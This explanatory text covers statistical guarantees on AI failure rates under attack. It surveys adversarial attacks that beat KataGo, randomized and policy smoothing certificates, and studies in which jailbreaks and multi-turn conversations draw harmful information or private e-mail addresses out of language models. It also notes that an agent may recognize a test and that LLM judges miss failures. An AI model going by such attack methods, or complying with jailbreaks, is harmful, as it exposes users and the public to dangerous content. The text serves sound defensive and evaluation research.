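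The same geometry applies to a whole episode. Suppose a robot reads ten sensors at each of 1,000 steps, every reading contains independent noise with standard deviation σ, and nothing else varies. The noise in one episode is a vector of 10,000 numbers with a typical length of 100σ. If 0.1% of these vectors lead to failure, at least half of all vectors lie within 3.1σ of one that does. An *attack budget* B limits how far an attacker may change the inputs over one episode, and here a budget of 3.1σ can be enough to cause a failure. The attacker may need more in practice, because the inequality only shows that a nearby failure exists, and the attacker has to alter early readings before seeing the later noise.

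Real inputs do not follow a normal distribution, and researchers disagree about how much this geometry explains. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre. Several of these networks classified most random points correctly, but those points lay close to misclassified ones. According to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), one of the networks made no errors on 20 million random points. That result gives an upper bound of about 0.00000015 on the network's error rate, but it does not give a minimum distance from a point to the nearest error.

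Spheres are *concentrated*, meaning that almost every point is close to any set that is not too small. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure this property for real images. They found that concentration accounts for only a small part of the weakness of existing image classifiers, as *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports. Most errors close to real images are therefore avoidable, but counting failures on random images does not show whether a particular classifier has them.

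### Attackers who act during the episode

Some attackers respond to the robot's actions at each step. If a tester fixes the attacker's strategy, the attacker becomes part of the environment and the earlier formulas apply. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the failure probability against this attacker is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. If the tester draws a new attacker at random for each episode, the bound applies to the average failure probability over those attackers. Neither result bounds the failure probability against a better attacker.

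Random interference can be a poor substitute for a targeted attack. *When Actions Disappear*, a 2026 paper on game-playing agents, studies an attacker who blocks some of an agent's moves during play. In a family of simplified poker games, the targeted attacker's advantage over random blocking grew from a factor of 2.2 in a game with 50 states to 4.8 in one with 5,531.

A partner that is not trying to sabotage the task can also expose a weakness. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a policy that scores 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained to find its weaknesses. The policy relied on both agents moving around each other clockwise.

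Two policies with the same average can differ greatly in the worst case. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, built a card-game program that won 50.5% of its games against the reigning champion, ByteRL. Rubin then trained attackers against each program. They won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but 61.9% against a version of the new program, which plans ahead before each turn. The direct games and the attacks used somewhat different search settings, so the comparison is not exact.

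Training against many different opponents makes an agent less vulnerable to attackers but does not remove the vulnerability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents for a fighting game, some of which had trained against populations of opponents. These were harder to exploit than an agent without such training, but a newly trained attacker still won more than half its games against each of them. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently by playing defensively and using well-timed low kicks.

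Game theorists call an agent's loss to the best possible opponent its *exploitability*. For small games with known rules, one can compute it exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does. Elsewhere, researchers have to train an attacker and measure how often it wins. That win rate is only a lower bound on the worst case, because training may have missed a stronger attacker. A sampled test does not provide an upper bound on the worst case either, because its upper bound applies only to the average failure rate.

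### The attacks on KataGo

The best-known example is KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and users can set the number of search steps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 steps per move.

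An attacking program was trained in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. In the games themselves, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to prevent this early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the defended program. As a sampled test, those games give an upper bound of 0.3% on KataGo's chance of losing to that attacker.

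A second attacker, trained against the defended program, won 95.7% of 1,052 games even though KataGo used 4,096 search steps. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped, but the original version of KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million steps per move.

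Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so a tester who chose opponents for their strength would have had no reason to include them. Many players had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

People could copy the attack once it existed. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

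### Defences and retrained attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker had won none of 50 games against a new network that used just 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games even though KataGo now used 4,096 steps. The earlier 50 games had given an upper bound of 5.8% on the attacker's win rate, but that bound applied only to the attacker as it was before the further training.

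Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied later versions of this defence and two new ones. In one, they alternately trained the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board to each other more directly. The table shows how often attackers won, with KataGo's search steps per move in brackets where the source gives them:

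| Defence | Earlier attacker | Attacker trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Training on ring positions, 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| More training on ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Every defence in the table did well against the earlier attacker and badly against one that had trained on the defended program. Reaching the 92% took only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. A retrained attacker still won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 steps.

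Most of the successful attackers used some form of the ring attack, varying its size, its shape or the stones inside. To humans, these variants look much alike and are about equally easy to counter. The defended programs had learned to handle the variants they had encountered but not the general pattern. One attacker used a new attack, getting KataGo to give away two stones in a way that brought a dead group back to life. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 steps.

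The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the program from the nine rounds, and it won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo too hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less compute than finding it, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the program.

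A defence can look better than it is if nobody retrains the attacker against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the type of network KataGo uses with transformer layers and reduced the ring attack's success from 70% to 24%. But this was measured on 24 recorded games of the original attacker, which had never trained against the new network.

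KataGo has since moved to transformers, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The results above all come from older networks, so they do not show how often an attacker would beat the current one.

### Can a tester sample attackers too?

A manufacturer might reply that attackers are part of the deployment distribution. If some customers' warehouses have vandals, a proper sample of episodes includes vandals, and the bound covers them as it covers wet floors or careless staff.

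This is correct for attackers who do not adapt. Suppose a vandal knows nothing about the robot and tries n starting conditions at random from the test distribution. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at its upper bound of 0.001, this probability is 9.5% for 100 tries, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. A manufacturer can use the formula to decide how many tries to allow before the robot stops and calls for help.

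The formula stops applying after the first success if the vandal can repeat it. With the badly placed pallet, a random search takes 2,000 tries on average, but repeating the successful placement then works every time. An attacker who owns the same robot or has a copy of its software can make those tries in private. Feedback makes the search faster, as with the failure predictor for the simulated humanoid.

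A manufacturer could also hire attackers and treat each one as one trial. If none of 300 attackers drawn at random from some population succeeds, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of that population would succeed under the same conditions. Those conditions include each attacker's time and equipment, and the fact that each worked alone. Real attackers can share what they find. Once someone publishes a method, later attackers are no longer independent draws from the population the manufacturer sampled.

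More fundamentally, the policy itself affects what attackers do. Attackers choose methods that work against it, whereas the wetness of a floor does not depend on how well the robot brakes. Records of past attacks describe attackers who faced an earlier policy, and a defence that stops those attacks gives people a reason to look for others. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences of language-model agents, notes that the attacker always moves last. Image classifiers have gone through several rounds of this, according to *Position* (2025). Training against single-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, and attackers later overcame a defence against those too.

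A published test can help attackers too. If they read in the report that people in the test always walked upright, they learn that crawling may be worth trying. If the engineers fixed every failure the test revealed, the remaining failures are more likely to be in conditions the test did not include. The manufacturer can keep the details secret, but then buyers cannot judge whether the test resembles their own warehouses.

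A limit on how often attacks happen can still give a bound, even if every attack succeeds. If attackers interfere with at most 1% of episodes and the rest follow the test distribution, that 1% is the allowance κ for distribution shift, and the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. Locks, guards and access rules could lower the bound by making attacks rarer. But the bound is an average over all customers, and the risk may be higher for a customer whom an attacker targets.

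Another option is to make an attacker's practice less useful. The attackers in the Go experiments trained against frozen copies of the program, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it. But a robot defended this way would no longer follow the policy that the tester sampled, so the manufacturer would also lose the bound of 0.001 for ordinary episodes.

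## When added noise gives a bound against attacks

Sampled episodes can support a bound against every attacker within a budget if the agent adds random noise to its own observations. The designer chooses the noise, so its distribution is known exactly. The bound covers attackers who have a copy of the policy and attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose a robot fails whenever a distance sensor reads 2.137 metres, to the nearest millimetre. An attacker who can shift the reading slightly can produce that value at will. Suppose the robot then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to each reading before its policy receives it. The attacker can no longer set the exact value, and no shift gives a reading more than about a 0.4% chance of coming out as 2.137 metres. A wider range of dangerous readings would give the attacker a better chance, but the noise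 alone would also produce them more often during the test.

### Smoothing a single decision

This technique, *randomized smoothing*, was first developed for image classifiers. The smoothed classifier adds noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for normal noise. Suppose the classifier labels a fraction q of the noisy copies correctly, and an attacker changes the image by a distance r before the noise is added. The fraction of correct labels is then still at least:

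Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the worst case, the errors lie behind a flat boundary, as in the isoperimetric argument. If q is 0.999, the boundary is 3.09σ from the image, and the attacker can move the image straight towards it. The correct label remains the most common until the image reaches the boundary.

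The same 3.09σ helped the attacker in the isoperimetric argument, because the attacker saw the noisy image and could move it to a nearby failure. In randomized smoothing, the attacker must change the image before the noise is added.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49% of images against any change shorter than 0.5. This limit is small, since changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range is enough to reach it.

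### Attackers who react to earlier noise

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee to whole episodes. At every step, the agent adds fresh normal noise to each number in its observation and gives the result to its policy. Before that, the attacker may change the observation. If the changes at the T steps have lengths c₁ to c_T, the attack budget B limits their total Euclidean length:

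√(c₁² + c₂² + … + c_T²) ≤ B

The attacker can use the whole budget at one critical moment or spread it over the episode. Each change can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the earlier noise, but not on the noise the agent is about to add.

The proof for a single image does not cover such an attacker. It compares two noise distributions with the same shape, one centred on the original image and one on the changed image. In an episode, the agent's first action may reveal whether the first noise value was high or low. The attacker could then raise the second reading after a high value and lower it after a low one. Together, the two noisy readings would no longer follow a normal distribution shifted to a new centre, so the proof's comparison does not apply.

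Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula holds anyway. If an episode succeeds with probability q under noise alone, then under any attack within the budget it succeeds with probability at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − B/σ)

Earlier methods tried to guarantee that an attack could not change the agent's action at any step, and they gave no useful result if even one action could change. The new formula concerns only the outcome of the episode. In the video game Pong, for example, an attacker may change many of the agent's moves while the ball is far away without affecting who wins the point.

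### Why reacting does not help in the worst case

The proof replaces the attacker with simpler attackers that are at least as harmful in the worst case. Acting partly at random doesn't help an attacker, because in any situation at least one of the possible changes does as much harm as the random mixture.

The next step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about telling two distributions apart. Among all pairs of environment and policy that succeed with probability q without an attack, the lemma gives the pair whose success probability a given attack lowers most. That pair succeeds only in the episodes whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor.

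Kumar and colleagues then work backwards from the end of the episode. The history up to a given step determines how much of the budget is left. Normal noise has the same shape in every direction, so in the worst case only the length of a change matters. If the last two changes have lengths 3 and 4, a single change of length 5 at the earlier step does equal harm. Repeating this replacement moves the entire budget into one number in the first observation.

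The resulting attacker does not react to anything, and only one noisy number matters. The worst-case agent succeeds if the noise in that number is below σΦ⁻¹(q). The attacker adds B to the number, which reduces the success probability to the value given by the formula.

A real attacker may do far more damage by waiting for the right moment than by striking at the first step. The proof shows only that no attack on any agent can push the success probability below the value that a first-step attack reaches on the worst possible agent. Such an agent is easy to construct, because it only has to fail exactly when the noise in its first reading exceeds a threshold. So no formula can give a tighter bound that holds for all environments and policies.

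Later work on image classifiers reached a related result through *differential privacy*, the theory of how much a noisy answer reveals about the data behind it. In that work, the defence reacts rather than the attacker. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) processes an image in several noisy steps, each of which can depend on earlier results, and shows that this dependence does not shrink the guaranteed distance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also lets each step's privacy guarantee depend on earlier steps, as long as the total stays below a limit set in advance.

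### The running example with noise switched on

Suppose the tester runs 3,000 episodes with the noise switched on and no attacker, and none fails. With 95% confidence, the success probability under noise is then at least 0.999. The formula turns this into a bound on the failure probability under attack:

| Attack budget B | Bound on failure after 3,000 clean episodes | Clean episodes needed for a bound of 0.001 |
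|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.5σ | 0.5% | about 18,000 |
| σ | 1.8% | about 139,000 |
| 2σ | 14% | about 17 million |
| 3σ | 46% | about 5.3 billion |

The 95% confidence covers all budgets and all attackers together, because the only uncertain number is the success probability under noise. The tester does not have to hire any attackers or correct for how many there are.

Without the added noise, the same 3,000 episodes would give no bound against an attacker. The noise makes a bound possible because the tester knows how its distribution changes when an observation shifts. A sensor's natural noise is no substitute, because the tester rarely knows its exact distribution and an attacker may be able to alter the reading after that noise has entered. The added noise must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess the robot's next random numbers could cancel them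 out.

The general corrections for distribution shift would do much worse here. The ratio bound for updated policies is useless because the ratio between two shifted normal distributions has no upper limit. An additive allowance gives a bound, but a loose one. According to a formula in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), a shift of σ can change the probability of an event by up to 38 percentage points. Adding this to 0.1% gives a bound of about 38%, compared with 1.8% from policy smoothing. The additive bound is looser because it allows for the largest change from any starting probability, which is a rise from 31% to 69%, even though the same shift can raise 0.1% to at most 1.8%.

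### Long episodes use up the budget

Many attackers can tamper with every observation, so a limit per step is often more natural than a limit for the whole episode. If each change has Euclidean length at most b, then the changes over T steps, taken as a single vector, have length at most b√T.

Suppose the robot has one distance sensor, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 10 centimetres, and an attacker can shift every reading by up to 1 centimetre. In an episode of 100 steps, the attacker's total budget is 10 centimetres, or σ, and the bound on the failure probability is 1.8%. In an episode of 400 steps, the bound is 14%. In the 1,000 steps of the running example, the budget is 3.16σ and the bound is 53%. Keeping the bound at 1.8% over 1,000 steps would require limiting the attacker to about 3 millimetres per reading.

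Sometimes the tester can avoid part of this loss by splitting the task. If the 1,000 steps consist of ten separate deliveries of 100 steps, and 3,000 clean test deliveries support the 1.8% bound for each, the chance that any of the ten fails is at most about 18%. But this works only if an attack on one delivery cannot make the next one start under worse conditions than in the test.

### The first experiments

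Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two control problems, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Mountain Car (getting a car up a hill). They also tested it on two Atari games, Freeway and Pong, using images of 84 by 84 pixels as observations. For each noise level, they ran 10,000 episodes and computed a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the average reward under attack.

One can bound an average reward by applying the formula to the probability of reaching each reward level and adding up the results. In Cartpole, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. Kumar and colleagues computed a Clopper–Pearson bound for each step, using 1/200 of the total error allowance each time, then lowered each bound to account for the attack.

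They also tested agents that had no added noise, using an attack that used its budget only when a wrong action would greatly lower the score. In Cartpole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, these agents scored less under this attack than the smoothed agents were guaranteed to score under any attack of the same size.

The smoothed agents did much better under a similar attack than their guarantee required. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was too cautious or the attack too weak. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) later introduced a stronger attack and concluded that earlier work had overestimated how robust smoothed agents were. This is consistent with the proven bounds, because the scores under attack are still above them.

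The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. A single point takes about 100 steps, and the budget an attacker needs to affect every point grows with the square root of the number of points, so 21 points take about 4.6 times the budget for one. Guarding against that larger budget would require 4.6 times as much noise, which the agent cannot tolerate. The formula also has to allow for games in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, whereas each point in Pong starts almost afresh.

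### CROP and the search through possible actions

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from a limit on the attack at each step. One of its bounds is on the median reward across episodes. If the total budget b√T equals σ, the median under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the rewards under noise alone. If the budget is 2σ, the bound drops to the 2nd percentile.

They also derived a bound on the average reward, but it uses only the range of possible rewards, not the distribution of the observed ones. It subtracts about 80% of that range when the total budget is σ. In their experiments, it was much looser than the median bound.

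Another of their methods smooths each decision separately. The agent's network estimates the future reward of every possible action, and the method averages these estimates over many noisy copies of the observation. The further the best action's average is ahead of the others, the larger the change to the observation it can withstand. If an attacker could change the action at some step, the method follows both possibilities, building a tree of all the episodes that could result. The lowest total reward in the tree is a lower bound that holds for every episode, not just on average.

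This search requires an environment in which the same action always has the same effect. The tree can also become enormous. If an attacker can choose between two actions at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion possible episodes. Wu and colleagues shorten the search by cutting off branches and reusing earlier results.

A comparison using CROP covered nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a highway-driving simulation, and no method was best on all four. RadialRL, which trains against the worst changes to the agent's observations within a limit, had the strongest guarantees on Freeway. A version of SA-MDP, which trains the agent to keep its preferred action when its observations change, had the strongest on Pong. Some methods that scored equally well under actual attacks had very different guarantees.

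Agents tolerated much more noise in some games than in others. In Freeway, the researchers used noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, and more noise improved the guarantees of the more robust agents. In Pong, only values between about 0.01 and 0.03 suited most methods, and the tree search gave useful guarantees only against very small changes.

### Training agents to tolerate noise

More noise makes a given attack smaller relative to σ but also makes the agent's task harder. Suppose an attack has a budget of 3σ, so the bound for the running example is 46%. If the noise is doubled, the same attack has a budget of only 1.5 times the new σ. The bound falls to 5.6% if the robot still succeeds with probability 0.999. But if the extra noise makes it fail in 5% of episodes, the bound is 44%, almost as high as before.

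Much of the later work therefore tries to train agents that perform better under noise. *Breaking the Barrier* found that earlier smoothed agents earned low rewards even without an attack. Under the strongest attack it tested, its new agents earned 2.52 times as much reward as the best earlier smoothed agents when choosing from a list of actions, and 1.80 times as much when choosing on a continuous scale.

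Agents are usually trained with added noise in the hope that they learn to cope with it. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, also train the network to widen the gap between its estimates for the best and second-best actions. A second network, trained in the usual way, keeps the estimates realistic. In one version of Cartpole, this doubled the guaranteed reward for attack budgets between 0.5σ and 2.5σ. The gains on Atari games were smaller, and training took about twice as long in most environments. The method works only for agents that choose from a list of actions.

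Li and colleagues build on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which computes a bound on the average reward directly by optimization. They train agents to avoid variable results as well as low average rewards. Moderate caution raised the guaranteed reward in Cartpole, a simulated moon landing and a machine-maintenance problem, but too much caution lowered it. The maintenance problem illustrates a possible reason. A cautious policy repairs the machine well before it is likely to break, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change the decision. An overcautious policy spends money on unnecessary repairs.

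Their derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, although an attacker who waits for the right moment may do more damage to a given agent. Kumar and colleagues' theorem does not need this assumption. These improvements raise the success probability under noise, which gives the attacker more to overcome, but none of them removes the square root of T from the bound.

### What the bound still assumes

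The certificate applies only if the noise stays on when the policy is used. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) recommends turning it off, because in tests where agents had to find their way without colliding, smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut their success rate without an attack to about 65%. The paper treats the certificate only as a check that the policy does not overreact to small changes. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it leaves the policy in use without a guarantee. Even with the noise on, a success probability of 65% without an attack would guarantee a success probability of only 27% under an attack with a budget of σ.

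The bound also requires the attack's Euclidean length to stay within the budget. Euclidean length suits small changes to many numbers, but it can be a poor measure of how easy an attack is. Suppose a camera image has brightness values from 0 to 1 and the agent adds noise with σ = 0.1. A black sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels of a white wall changes 100 values by 1, so the change to a single image has length 10, or 100σ. Putting up a sticker is easy, but the bound for a change of this length is practically 100%.

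Policy smoothing gives a guarantee only against attacks that tamper with the agent's observations. It doesn't cover someone turning a pallet across the aisle, because that changes the warehouse itself, and the robot can crash even if it sees the pallet correctly. It also doesn't cover the attackers who beat KataGo, who won by placing stones, without tampering with its observations.

Finally, the environment has to behave as it did in the test, because an ordinary distribution shift makes the attacker's job easier. Suppose conditions in use raise the failure probability under noise from 0.1% to 1.1%. With an attack budget of σ, the bound on the failure probability under attack then rises from 1.8% to almost 10%.

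## Language-model agents as a test of the method

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' e-mails. The model can look up orders and issue refunds by calling other programs, known as tools. A failure is a refund to someone not entitled to one. The shop has no access to the model's weights, so counting failures in sampled episodes seems the obvious way to bound the risk.

An episode starts with a customer's first message and ends when the case is closed or after, say, 20 messages. To run one, the tester needs that first message, a set of order records, the result of every tool call and the customer's replies, which depend on what the agent wrote. The model's output is also partly random, so its sampling settings are part of the episode. A physics simulator supplies most of what happens in an episode with a walking robot, but there is no equivalent for what customers write,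 so the tester has to specify the distribution of customer messages.

If the tester draws on last year's e-mails, the bound covers customers like last year's. If a second language model plays the customers, the bound covers its imitation of them, which the agent may recognize as a test. If one message in ten is an attempted fraud, the bound covers that mixture. After 3,000 clean episodes the bound is 0.001 in all three cases, but it applies to a different distribution of episodes in each.

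Public test sets can differ greatly from ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. They may still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

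### A distribution written as a program

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions. A Lumos program picks items at random from a graph, such as questions linked by similar meaning, and turns them into a prompt. It sends the prompt to the model and passes the answer to a judge. After repeating this a set number of times, it computes a confidence interval. Anyone who can read the program can see which distribution the interval applies to.

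The language starts every run from the same state, but the programmer must ensure that external tools keep no memory between runs and do not change during the test. A language model used as a judge, for example, needs a fresh session for each run. The shop would have to restore its order records and clear the agent's memory before every episode. If the vendor updated the model during the test, the episodes would no longer come from one distribution.

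Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images. They took 200 images from a driving simulator for each combination of three questions and two kinds of weather, and computed 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the rate of correct answers. When Qwen2-VL-7B was asked whether a right turn was possible, the interval was 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain.

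The paper describes the result in rain as a critical safety failure. But the road was clear in all of these images, so the correct answer was always yes and the model's mistake was excessive caution. A program that always answered yes would have scored perfectly, even though it would also turn when an obstacle was in the way. The question about braking is a better test because only some of the images show a barrier. In clear weather, Llava-1.5-7B answered it correctly 19–30% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

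### Conversations that contain attacks

One of the programs in *Lumos* re-expresses an earlier test of whole conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, took 68 harmful goals from a public benchmark, 28 involving chemical or biological dangers and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal they collected 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined four distributions over conversations:

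- Questions picked at random, each with a 20% chance of a *jailbreak*, a text meant to get around the model's safeguards.
- A path along the links between questions.
- A path that ends at a question close to the harmful goal.
- A path that tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

They sampled 50 conversations for every combination of goal and distribution. GPT-4o judged whether any answer in a conversation gave away the harmful information. The table shows 95% intervals for the probability of that happening in the cybercrime scenarios, as medians over the 40 goals:

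| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Path | Path ending near the goal | Path reacting to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

DeepSeek-R1 failed most often on the distribution with jailbreaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed least often on it. A tester who used only that distribution would have greatly underestimated Claude's failure rate on the others. Because the sample is small, even a model that passes all 50 conversations has an upper limit of 7% on its failure rate.

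Tests of this kind are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. The intervals are for an average over random draws from the distributions, even though the distributions contain attacks. The lower ends still apply to attackers, because an attacker can draw at random too. If at least 19.5% of conversations about some goal succeed, someone who tries ten independent ones has at least about an 89% chance of success. The upper ends don't limit attackers who choose their own conversations, since even the fourth distribution reacts to the model only by a fixed rule.

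The results also support testing whole conversations. Wang and colleagues asked the same questions one at a time and measured how often the answers were harmful. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound for conversations exceeded that rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and distribution. Some of the gap is expected because a conversation has several chances to produce a harmful answer, but the models also answered questions mid-conversation that they had refused when asked alone.

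### Every likely answer to a sampled prompt

A sampled conversation shows only one of the many answers the model could have given to each question. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of a bad answer, with no sampling error. It uses the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) to extend the most probable unfinished answer first, and it checks each finished answer with a fixed program. The lower bound is the total probability of the bad answers found so far. The upper bound adds the probability of everything still unexplored.

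The prompts still have to be sampled. Wadhwa and colleagues paired ordinary requests with adversarial instructions and drew 300 such pairs for each of three tasks. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a bad answer exceeded 10%, then computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts about private e-mail addresses were risky for each of five open models. For insecure code, the share was at least 27% for every model. For toxic text, the lower bounds ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 83–90% for three of the others.

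As with the drone in random wind conditions, the guarantee combines two probabilities. If at least 42% of prompts each have more than a 10% chance of eliciting an address, a single answer to a random prompt has at least a 4.2% chance of revealing one.

An upper bound is harder to get, because BEAVER leaves some prompts undecided. For Qwen3-4B and toxic text, it found 54 prompts risky and 142 safe, and left the other 104 undecided. The lower bound of 14% counts the undecided prompts as safe, but an upper bound has to count them as risky, which makes it about 58%.

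Chaudhary and colleagues combined BEAVER with Lumos to test whether jailbreaks make models reveal private e-mail addresses. They drew 50 prompts from each of ten distributions and averaged the resulting bounds, which put Qwen3-4B's chance of a leak between 24% and 48%. When they sampled one answer per prompt under the model's default settings, the interval was only 1–6%. They attribute the difference to those settings, because BEAVER uses the model's unaltered probabilities. A user who changes the settings could face a much higher risk than the 1–6% measured under the defaults.

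BEAVER needs the probability of every next token, which companies seldom provide for their commercial models. The answers in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long. A refund case may run to thousands of tokens, with tool results in between, and the number of possible continuations grows far too quickly for BEAVER to explore them.

### When the judge misses failures

Every bound in this section also depends on the second premise, that the test records failures correctly. Deciding whether a refund was justified means reading a long exchange, so testers often leave it to another language model. Let s be the share of failures that this judge catches and f the share of good episodes that it wrongly reports as failures. The recorded failure rate is then:

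s·p + f·(1 − p)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to adjust the limit in an acceptance test. Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures (s = 0.8) and never raises a false alarm. The recorded failure rate is then 0.8p. If 3,000 episodes pass without a recorded failure, that rate is at most 0.001, so p is at most 0.001/0.8 = 0.00125. If s is unknown, the test gives no bound on p.

The tester can estimate s from failures people have labelled. If the judge catches 80 out of 100, the true share could be as low as 71%. Splitting the 5% error allowance equally between the two estimates gives an upper bound of 0.0017 on p. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) similarly bounds the share of attacks that a judge misses. It assumes that the labelled attacks are an independent sample of the attacks the judge will face.

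For rare failures, that assumption is hard to meet. The shop's agent has not failed in 3,000 episodes, so the shop has none of its failures to label. It would have to use failures of a weaker agent or invent some. But a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads. It may catch a weak agent's clumsy mistakes but miss a strong agent's subtler ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another.

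*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends having people check a random sample of episodes. This works well for common failures. To support a ceiling of 0.001 on the failure rate, however, people would have to read about 3,000 episodes without finding a failure, so the judge would save them no work. False alarms are less of a problem, because a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 30 good episodes in 3,000, and a person can read those.

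Asking the same judge repeatedly hardly helps, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels used for calibration also contain errors, the calibration measures how often the judge agrees with people, not how often it is right.

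Judge errors may matter little when failures are common. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) tested how often agents choose a suitable tool, using 1,000 trials per bound. People agreed with the judge on 93% of 200 outcomes, and correcting the outcomes it had wrongly approved in two of the tests moved the bounds by at most 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is tolerable if an agent chooses badly half the time, but it is 50 times the ceiling of 0.001.

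### Related prompts

Testers often create many prompts by varying a few templates. Suppose the shop's 3,000 first messages are 25 variations on each of 120 complaints. If the agent mishandles one version of a complaint, it will probably mishandle others, so the 3,000 results contain less information than 3,000 independent ones would.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between results in the same group. For groups of size m, they calculate the effective sample size by dividing the number of results by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so for estimating an average, the 3,000 messages are worth about 880 independent ones. Real correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the effective sample size was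 407.

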